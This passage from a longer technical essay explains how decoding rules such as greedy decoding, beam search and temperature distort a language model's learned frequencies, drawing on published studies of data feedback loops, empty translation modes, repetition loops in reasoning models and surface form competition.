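Text and labels that models produce end up on the internet, where developers collect training data for new models. If a decoding rule exaggerates a habit, the next model learns the exaggerated version, and its decoding rule can exaggerate it again.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers in which nurses and doctors look the same. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors. A model that samples labels will label two thirds of new photographs "nurse", which leaves the proportion unchanged. A model that picks the most likely label will label all of them "nurse", so the share of photographs labelled "nurse" grows with each new training set.

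They also prove a limit on this drift. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, and the model's rate of some behaviour never differs from the rate in its training data by more than δ. If the model's error does not grow as the data accumulate, its rate stays within

δ × (m + k) / m

of the original human rate, however many rounds follow. If models supply 80% of new data, the multiplier is 5. An error of 1 percentage point can then never grow beyond 5 points, while an error of 20 points could grow to 100, which is no limit at all.

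Two experiments with image labels had very different results. In one, women made up 70% of the people in certain categories of photograph, and the first model labelled 90% of the people in those categories female. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, that figure was 97%. In categories with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men.

In the other experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. The classifier always chose the most likely label, yet the share of dogs among its labels grew by only 0.8 percentage points. The change was small because most of these images were easy to recognise, so the most likely label was usually the true one. Greedy choice distorts frequencies most when the context leaves the right answer uncertain.

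Taori and Hashimoto ran the same kind of loop on GPT-2, which completed sentences taken from the internet. Again, 80% of new examples came from the model.

| After 13 rounds | Top-p at 0.9 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per text | from 0.4 to 0.6 | from 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Toxic completions | steady at 14.5% | from about 14.5% to 11.5% |

The quotation marks came from repetitive text, which beam search greatly amplified through the feedback loop. But beam search also reduced toxicity through the same loop. Toxicity was a minority behaviour, with a rate of 23% in the human data.

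Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested more decoding rules in a later study, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 on Wikipedia articles, had them write continuations, and trained the next generation on these from the same starting model. They repeated this for nine generations with no new human continuations. Their diversity score is lower when a text repeats itself, and human text scored 88.8.

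| Decoding rule | GPT-2, first and last generation | SmolLM2, first and last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 94.9, 99.8 | 90.8, 91.6 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 92.3, 86.7 | 87.4, 47.4 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 87.8, 25.1 | 83.0, 24.4 |
| Beam search | 16.8, 10.9 | 6.8, 2.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.0, 0.7 | 7.0, 3.0 |

At T = 0.9, the first generation was about as diverse as human text, but by the last generation diversity had fallen by about 70%. Such a mild setting can do this because its effect compounds over generations. By the log-odds rule, if each generation learns the previous one's frequencies perfectly, nine rounds of sampling at T = 0.9 multiply the log-odds by 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.6, which turns a 70 to 30 split into 90 to 10.

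Sampling at T = 1 worked well only for SmolLM2, whose MAUVE score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 by the last generation. GPT-2's score fell from 0.90 to 0.07. GPT-2's last generation was more diverse than human text, which suggests that it had learned from its predecessors' stray tokens and added more. Successive models can therefore drift from human text if their probabilities are slightly wrong, even when the decoding rule adds no distortion.

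Social bias can also grow when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on professional biographies, then repeatedly on biographies it generated at T = 0.9 from the first 30 tokens of real ones. They measured the gender gap in the model's accuracy at recognising a person's profession. The gap rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 15.8 after one round of training on generated text and 19.4 after five.

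A developer who watched only the model's score on a general knowledge test would have missed the first rise, because that score had barely changed. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of real openings, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back at 13.5 after five, when the model's general knowledge had largely collapsed. Proskurina and colleagues did not repeat the loop at T = 1, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lower temperature from that of the model's learning errors.

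## Why the most probable text can be empty or dull

Few people would write the most probable version of the earlier text with ten 70 to 30 choices. For a longer text, the most probable output can be one that almost nobody would write, even if the model has learned the human frequencies perfectly.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the more likely result on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will see it.

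If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads, and only one has 100. Together, the sequences with exactly 60 heads have a probability of 8%, and those with 50 to 70 heads have a probability of 97%.

Information theorists call this large group of ordinary sequences the typical set. A sequence x of n tosses belongs to it if

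| −(1/n) log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy of one toss, about 0.673 nats for this coin, and ε is a small tolerance. The first term is the average of −log p over the tosses. It is 0.673 for a sequence with 60 heads and 0.511 for one with 100. If ε is 0.041, the typical set is exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. By the law of large numbers, the probability that a sequence is typical approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, however small ε is.

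Aboulalaâ applies the same idea to language. In ordinary text, the average negative log-probability per token is close to the entropy of the language, whereas text made by choosing the most probable option at every step is entirely predictable and carries almost no information. A perfect imitator of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would produce about 60 heads in 100 flips when sampling at T = 1, but 100 heads every time under greedy decoding or beam search.

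Suppose people toss a coin 100 times, with a 60% chance of heads each time, and write down the results. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which consists entirely of the more common outcome. Now suppose one person in a billion forgets and hands in a blank sheet. The blank sheet has a probability of 10⁻⁹, about 15 trillion times that of 100 heads, so it is the mode. Sampling would produce it about once in a billion attempts, but an exact search for the mode would return it every time. With only ten tosses, the blank sheet would be far less probable than all heads, which has a probability of 0.6%.

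A search over whole outputs can therefore select something very rare over a series of common choices, but greedy decoding cannot do this at a single step.

### Empty translations

Researchers first saw this problem in machine translation. By 2017 they had noticed that widening the beam made translations shorter and often worse. But beam search only approximates the mode, and nobody had examined the real mode on a large scale.

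In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English news sentences. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. The program therefore didn't have to list every possible translation.

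| Search method | BLEU score | Length relative to human translation | Missed the mode | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 102% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 100% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 6% | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences they tested. Beam search gave good results only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, and even a beam of 100 missed it for 54% of sentences. They conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

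A larger and more carefully tuned model had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Empty modes were more common for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the original model's mode was almost always empty. Banning translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence helped only a little, because many of the new modes were still less than half as long as the source. Stahlberg and Byrne thought this happened because the models failed to represent whether a translation conveys the content of the original. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example that fits this view, in which the empty translation ranked first among a model's ten most probable translations of one sentence and the best of the ten ranked last.

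In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) disputed the diagnosis. MAP decoding means searching for the mode, which they argued reveals little about the rest of what a model has learned. They therefore drew 1,000 samples at T = 1 for each sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala.

On test sentences between English and German, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 44% to 49% of sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data, it appeared for 5% to 8%. The empty output appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and when it did, it made up only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average.

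These results are compatible with Stahlberg and Byrne's, because an output with a probability of one in a thousand is still the mode if every other output is less probable. The models spread their probability this thinly. All 1,000 samples were different for more than 40% of test sentences between English and German, and for up to 87% in the other language pairs.

On sentences held back from the training data, the models' samples roughly matched human translations in length, word choice and word order. Beam search output was usually shorter and less like the training data. The models had therefore learned these human frequencies fairly well, and beam search distorted them.

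A single sample was still a worse translation than beam search's output. On METEOR, another score of similarity to a human translation, English-to-German samples averaged 20.5 on the test sentences, while beam search scored 34.9. Eikema and Aziz also drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. This scored 31.5 on the same sentences and beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala. The method is unlikely to choose an empty sample because it resembles none of the others.

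### Why wider beams can make translations worse

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example of how a wide beam reaches the empty output. A model translated a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand into English. The table shows the most probable output overall, which is empty, and the most probable outputs of 4, 8, 10 and 12 tokens. The probabilities are calculated from the published log-probabilities, assuming these are natural logarithms.

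| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 in 2,700 |
| Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,000 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

Stopping at the first step has a probability of 1 in 2,700, and many opening words are likely to be more probable. In that case, a beam of five drops the empty output immediately, but a much wider beam keeps it. The empty output is already complete, so its probability stays the same, while the probability of every unfinished output falls with each added token. By the time those outputs are finished, they are all less probable than the empty one.

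The fall in quality as beams widen is called the beam search curse. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports English-to-French BLEU scores of 36.4 with a beam of 5, 32.8 with a beam of 100 and 14.7 with a beam of 500. The best width varies, and in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) the English-to-German score peaked with a beam of 10.

Widening the beam can also make models use the wrong language more often. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found this in multilingual translation models, and *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found a similar effect in Command R, a large language model from Cohere. When users wrote in one language and asked for an answer in a different, non-Indo-European language, 73.9% of greedy answers were in the right language, compared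 with 65.6% with a beam of 10. Beam search at its best width still did better on this measure than top-p sampling.

Translation systems therefore use narrow beams, which *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still describes as common practice. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) says that beam search works well when the length of a good output is fairly predictable.

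Meister and colleagues asked why a narrow beam works better than the exact search it is supposed to approximate. Their answer uses a token's surprisal, −log p, which is large when the token is unexpected. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, people prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly. For example, in "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals the start of a new clause. Without it, "you" would both signal the new clause and convey its subject.

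The empty translation is very uneven, since it consists of one highly surprising step. Exact search accepts that step because it avoids the cost of all the later ones. A narrow beam drops a partial text immediately after a very surprising token, so it cannot make this trade. Meister and colleagues express the difference as a penalty. Their search maximises

log p(y) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − mₜ)²

where uₜ is the surprisal of the token chosen at step t, and mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step. With λ at zero, this is exact search for the mode. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes the greedy output, and a similar penalty on sets of partial texts gives beam search.

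In their translation tests, BLEU scores were higher when surprisal varied less within a sentence. Penalizing uneven surprisal also kept BLEU at about 36 with a beam of 500. But the two penalties that measured evenness most directly worked least well, and the more effective ones also penalized high surprisal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding very improbable tokens. Even surprisal also doesn't make an output typical, since a run of 100 heads is atypical although every toss has the same surprisal.

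### Does an empty mode mean that the model is wrong?

Stahlberg and Byrne treated it as a model error when the most probable translation was empty. Other researchers suggested causes, including a training method that leads models to underestimate how much better a full translation is than a short one. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem if its training data contain a little noise.

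Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally common. With probability ε, the training data instead contain one of 10 equally likely bad outputs, such as a blank line or a copy of the source. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable only if ε exceeds one third, meaning they make up more than a third of the data for that sentence.

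Suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. A bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One faulty example in a trillion would be far more than enough, although someone sampling from the model would almost never see the bad output. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Like the stock excuse "Traffic" earlier, they become the mode because the good outputs divide their probability among many wordings.

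This account predicts that the empty output should be the mode more often for longer inputs, because they have more valid outputs. This can happen even if the probability of the empty output falls. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in a Chinese-to-English translation model. The probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence grew, but too slowly to offset the growing number of alternatives.

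They also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, using that model and a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories. These outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the required length left room for a full sentence. This is evidence against the models misjudging probable text in general, since ruling out the empty output didn't expose another kind of bad text. Exact search requires so much computation that this test was limited to 12 tokens, but Stahlberg and Byrne found similar results at ordinary translation lengths. On about half of their test sentences, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, slightly above the 37.0 of beam search.

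Fixing the output's length would not remove every distractor. Yoshida and colleagues point out that if a model copies its input with a probability of one in a billion, the copy has a normal length and will still be more probable than any single good translation of a long enough sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues show that a model with an empty mode is not necessarily wrong, but they do not claim that real models are right. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, the larger model had half as many empty modes as the smaller one on the same sentences, which suggests that learning errors contribute to them. Whether a blank translation is an error also depends on whom the model is supposed to imitate. A careful translator would not leave a sentence blank, but a model that perfectly imitates a corpus with blank lines should sometimes do so.

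### Tasks with few valid answers

If the most probable output is bad because good outputs split the probability among themselves, this should rarely happen in tasks with only one or two right answers. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by training the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar. To measure how many answers a task allows, they took several human answers to the same input and counted the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to the length of the answers. Human translations differed much more than human corrections.

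Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, while grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then stayed level. In grammar correction, beam search with widths above 10 always found the mode (the most probable output), and the modes were not too short. In translation, even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. The grammar model gave its most probable answer 40% of the probability on average, so few other answers could be nearly as probable.

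The same pattern appeared among individual sentences, though less strongly. Where human translators disagreed more, the model's 100 most probable translations held less of the total probability (a rank correlation of −0.53). Disagreement only weakly predicted whether greedy search would miss the mode (a correlation of 0.24).

Inflection, the task of producing a word form such as the German plural "Brüder" from "Bruder", nearly always has one right answer. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) tested models in 90 languages. The Transformer's most probable output was never empty, and greedy search failed to find that output less than 1% of the time.

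The empty answer was not especially improbable in these models. Its probability under the Transformer, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about 1 in 700, higher than the 1 in 2,700 for the Thai headline. It was not the most probable output because the best answer had a probability of about 54%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it supports the explanation that the number of good alternatives determines whether the empty output is the most probable.

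Forster and colleagues also found evidence for a different explanation, that empty modes result from too little training data. A second type of model, based on a hidden Markov model, had an empty mode for 8.65% of words in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but for almost none in languages with at least 10,000. For Zarma, a West African language with 56 examples, the figure was 81.25%. Translation may require more data than anyone can collect, in which case the empty modes of translation models would partly reflect poor learning. Forster and colleagues do not choose between the two explanations, and both could be true.

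### The likelihood trap

Highly probable text can be poor even when it isn't short. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) generated 100 continuations of equal length for a given opening, with probabilities ranging from very low to very high. People rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, so the most probable continuations were among the poorly rated ones. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

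Their result seems to conflict with that of Yoshida and colleagues, who found that fixed-length modes were fluent. The difference may come from the tasks. A translation has to follow its source and the stories were short, whereas a web page can continue in many different ways. Repetitive text is another low-entropy distractor, and it has more room to develop in longer passages.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues compared decoding rules using 30-token continuations from GPT-2. People rated top-p sampling highest and plain sampling at T = 1 lowest, so they preferred text that was more probable than a typical sample but less probable than the most probable text.

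### Larger and newer models

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, and of two instruction-following models that other researchers had trained from it. They gave each model 1,000 requests.

| Model | Requests with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, post-trained | 16% |
| Guanaco, post-trained | 7.7% |

The problem persisted in the base model, even though it had far more parameters than the translation models. Post-training greatly reduced the problem, probably because the training examples always contained full replies. The empty modes that remained in Alpaca and Guanaco mostly followed open-ended questions, while the base model's non-empty modes mostly answered factual questions that have only one answer. Some non-empty modes were also bad. Alpaca's most probable reply to 46 requests was a placeholder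 for "no output", and Guanaco's most probable reply was often a piece of the request.

To avoid several kinds of bad output at once, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a partial reply would turn out well, and used it to guide a beam search on the base model. People preferred the guided replies 55% of the time and the ordinary beam search replies 30.5% of the time. The classifier learned from general quality scores, so it may have improved the replies in ways other than removing the degenerate ones.

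Published tests of exact modes in the much larger models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that covers the same LLaMA experiments, reports that the instruction-tuned models' modes were usually good when not empty. Current chat models have had much more post-training than Alpaca, so they may have fewer empty modes, but this is a guess. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) warns that the link between probability and quality may change after post-training, because developers have trained these models to produce only text that a reward model rates highly.

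## When the model's first choice is not what most people do

When there are two options and the model has learned the human rates, greedy decoding removes any habit that fewer than half of people have. With an imperfect model, greedy decoding can instead produce such a habit every time. This can happen when people usually do the right thing but the right thing depends on the situation. A model that can't tell the situations apart splits its probability among all the right things, while a habit that looks the same in every situation keeps its full probability and can become the most probable option.

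In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) proved a simple version of this. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer and sometimes repeat one passage until they reach the length limit.

### Five routes that look the same

Their Proposition 3.1 supposes n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the demonstrator takes a "hard" action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an "easy" action a₀ with probability p. Each situation has its own hard action, but the easy action is always the same. The learner has to ignore which situation it is in. If it gives the actions probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ, its average log-loss is

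−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where the sum runs over the n hard actions. As in the e-mail example, the loss is lowest when each probability equals the action's share of the pooled data. The easy action therefore gets p, and each hard action gets (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n.

Suppose a demonstrator is walking through a maze and reaches a junction with five routes. She takes the correct route 70% of the time, goes back to the start 30% of the time, and never takes a wrong route. A model that can't tell the routes apart gives each of them 14% and going back 30%. The temperature formula then gives these rates of going back:

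| Decoding rule | Model that knows the correct route | Model that can't tell the routes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| Sampling at T = 0.2 | 1.4% | 90% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

Both models have learned exactly how often the demonstrator goes back, but sharpening makes one model never go back and the other always go back. Comparing a model's probability of a bad habit with the human rate is therefore not enough to predict what greedy decoding will do. Sampling at T = 1 restores the human rate of going back, but the model that can't tell the routes apart still takes a wrong route 56% of the time, while the demonstrator never takes one.

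In the earlier example, being unable to recognise quick scripts helped the model under greedy decoding, because it never left out the input check. Including the check was correct in every program, so it remained the most probable action when the programs were pooled. In the maze, the correct action varies from case to case, so pooling splits the probability of acting correctly among different actions.

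In a language model, an action can be a chunk of tokens, such as the next step of a proof. The right next step depends on the problem, but the model can restate a known fact at almost any point. Greedy decoding ranks single tokens instead of chunks, so the proposition predicts its choices only roughly. The proposition also describes an extreme case, since a real model can usually predict the right step better than chance.

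### Testing the maze

Pipis and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million walks through mazes like this one. At every point, the demonstrator moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking one of the five routes at random. It often went back and forth between the start and the junction.

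In mazes with shorter routes, the model learned to recognise the correct route, and greedy decoding produced no loops. The demonstrator had the same 30% habit in both kinds of maze, so whether greedy decoding removed the habit or amplified it depended on how hard the correct choice was to learn.

(These are corrected figures. A reader pointed out an error in how the original experiments handled padding, the filler tokens at the end of training examples. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models and reached the same main conclusions.)

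### Small errors that come back

Loops can also arise when no choice is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the demonstrator picked one of the five routes at random on each visit to the junction and returned to the start after a dead end. A perfect model would give each route a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few percentage points, and they tended to be too high for the same routes when it returned to the junction.

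Greedy decoding turned these small preferences into loops. The model reached the goal in 44% of mazes and visited its most-used route about 12 times on average. At the nonzero temperatures Pipis and colleagues tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time and visited its most-used route about twice.

The model might have been copying its own earlier choices. To check this, Pipis and colleagues looked at the model's second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never picks. That option was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the top option. Some of the preference was therefore present in the model's probabilities before it had any choice to copy.

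Greedy decoding would have trouble here even if the model were perfect and gave each of the five routes exactly 20%. It would need a fixed rule to break the tie, and always taking the first route on the list would also produce a loop. The demonstrator succeeds because she chooses at random, which greedy decoding cannot imitate.

When the demonstrator became just 10 percentage points less likely to take any route she had already tried, the greedy model never repeated a route and reached the goal every time.

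### Loops in competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues also tested nine openly available reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

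| Model | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters. Within each family, smaller models looped more, and all the models looped less as the temperature rose.

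The OpenThinker3 models learned from reasoning that QwQ-32B wrote, so they imitate another model instead of people. This makes the comparison cleaner, because researchers can run QwQ-32B under the same decoding rule as its students. QwQ-32B loops in 4% of greedy responses, and a perfect copy would too. The smallest student loops in 30%, which suggests that it learned imperfectly.

The result depends little on how many repeats count as a loop. Requiring 60 repeats instead of 20 lowered the smallest student's looping rate only from 30% to 27%. A much looser definition, a 10-gram appearing ten times, raised the rate to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases that the researchers read were harmless, such as a formula that the model used several times.

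If loops arise when the next step is hard to find, harder problems should cause more of them. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each contest paper by how often a model solved them at T = 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Most other models showed the same pattern, but the two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating how they would present it, so the difficulty of the mathematics can't explain those loops.

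One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops closely resembles the maze. The problem involved twelve letters arranged into six two-letter words, and the model kept repeating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took the text from just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times. They asked GPT-5 whether each continuation contained an insight that would help solve the problem.

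| Temperature | Student's continuations with an insight | Teacher's continuations with an insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

### Why a higher temperature helps without repairing the model

A loop continues only if the model keeps picking the easy action. In the five-route example, greedy decoding is certain to go back ten times in a row. At T = 0.2 the chance is about 35%, so even a little randomness ends most loops within ten choices. The chance falls to 0.06% at T = 0.5 and six in a million at T = 1.

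But changing the temperature doesn't help the model identify the correct route. At any temperature above zero, it still takes four wrong routes for every correct one, and only better learning would change that ratio.

Pipis and colleagues measured this drawback in a version of the maze where the demonstrator sometimes explored. At the junction, she took the correct route 50% of the time, took a wrong one 20%, and went back 30%. At T = 1, the trained model reached the goal within the permitted length in 72% of mazes, while the demonstrator nearly always did. The model's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the version with five equally common routes, where the model's errors were small, its walks at T = 1 were about as long as the demonstrator's.

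With longer walks, a model can also match the human error rate at each junction but make more errors over a whole walk. If the model and people both go back 30% of the time at a junction, the model still goes back more often per walk because it reaches the junction more often.

Similarly, on AIME, the OpenThinker3 students seldom looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a "stopgap" and suggest changing the training data, for example by adding short hints at the steps that are hard for a student.

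### How repetition feeds on itself

Repetition was a well-known problem before reasoning models existed. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* compared decoding rules using 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 large for each rule. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. The table also gives each text's perplexity under the model, which is lower for more predictable text.

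| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |

The model repeated itself about as often as people do when sampled at T = 1, but about 260 times as often with greedy decoding. It had therefore learned roughly the right overall rate of repetition, and greedy decoding amplified it.

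Greedy decoding can amplify a rare behaviour because each repetition makes the next one more probable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found this effect for the vast majority of phrases tested, even randomly chosen ones. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated each of 3,000 sentences 100 times and recorded the probability that a model trained on Wikipedia articles gave to every token. More than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off.

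This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences. In one example, the model wrote that a lunar crater lay "on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated the sentence over and over.

Suppose the probability of another repetition levels off at 90%, with a single alternative at 10%. The repetition then ends after about 10 sentences on average when sampling at T = 1 and about 82 at T = 0.5, but it never ends under greedy decoding.

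People seldom write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia data repeated the one before. But once a text has repeated a sentence five times, another repetition may be a reasonable prediction, because the few human texts with that many repetitions include things like song lyrics and spam. An imitation model can predict such texts accurately and still get stuck repeating a sentence, because greedy decoding takes it into contexts that people rarely create.

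The maze experiments support this account. Pipis and colleagues changed one training walk in a thousand so that it went back and forth between the start and the junction in a fixed loop. Once the retrained model began to loop, its probability of going back rose towards 1 with each visit. When the model was trained without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant or fell.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) also trace the problem to training data. They found that repetition in the data correlates strongly with repetition in the model's output, and they greatly reduced repetition in the output by making the model pay less attention to repeated words during training. They argue that earlier remedies worked for the same reason. Their explanation is compatible with self-reinforcement, since a model could learn from a few repetitive texts that repetition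 tends to continue.

In his thesis, *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training*, Arora (2024) links repetition to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. He estimates that greedy decoding led to over 70% more errors than the model would have made if every context had come from human text. These extra errors correlated strongly with degenerate output.

Loops also occur in commercial use. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the code of financial software. Under greedy decoding, loops affected 75% to 80% of its batch runs and raised the processing time from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. Beam search with a width of five removed the loops, but only if it stopped as soon as it had five complete outputs. Without that setting, the repetition rate was still 60%. This is one company's account of its own system, but it suggests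 that beam search can prevent loops when a task has a natural end and the search stops there.

### Does the most common output stay on top?

Greedy decoding and beam search depend on which outputs the model ranks highest, and even a fairly accurate model can rank the top few in the wrong order.

Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, studied how this happens in an artificial language with seven tokens and texts of at most ten tokens. The language has about 12 million possible texts, few enough for a computer to rank them all. The researchers compared the most probable texts at four stages: the true distribution, training texts sampled from it, a model trained on those texts, and the texts a decoding rule produces from the model.

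The mode recovery cost is how far down a later ranking you must go to find all the k most probable texts from an earlier one. For example, if the most probable text in the true distribution comes fourth in the model's ranking, the cost for k = 1 is 4.

The comparison covered three kinds of true distribution. In the first, each token depended on the tokens before it. In the second, every text had its own random probability. The third was a mixture of the two, meant to resemble real data, which has regular patterns and exceptions.

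The most probable texts were hardest to recover for the mixture. The training texts were a poor guide to them, and the trained model was a worse one. Beam search and sampling also found fewer of the model's own most probable texts when it had been trained on the mixture. In the fully patterned language, the model sometimes recovered the most probable texts better than its training data did, probably because the same type of network had generated the language.

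The experiment used small networks of an older type, so its results don't show how often large language models miss the most common human output. They do identify data collection as a separate source of error. If every long text in a training set occurs once, all of them are equally frequent, and the model has to infer from other texts which one people would write most often.

### One answer in many wordings

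When most people give the same answer but word it differently, as the employees who lied did with "almost" and "nearly", a minority's answer can become the model's first choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues studied this in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), using multiple-choice tests in which a program picks the listed answer that the model rates most probable.

In one multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" gets a higher probability. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

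Holtzman and colleagues note that this matters less when a model writes freely, because its answer is likely to be valid if most of the probability goes to valid wordings. That holds for sampling, but greedy decoding can still go wrong. Suppose people answer the question about North America as follows, and treat each wording as a single option:

| Answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| "Canada" | 25% |
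| "United States" | 20% |
| "USA" | 18% |
| "I don't know" | 15% |
| "America" | 12% |
| "The US" | 10% |

Sixty per cent of people name the right country, but greedy decoding always produces "Canada". At a temperature of 0.5, the share of answers naming the right country falls from 60% to 53%, and the share naming Canada rises from 25% to 34%.

For multiple-choice tests, Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording like "whirlpool bath" is improbable after both, so the division largely cancels its disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a common-sense test and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another science test.

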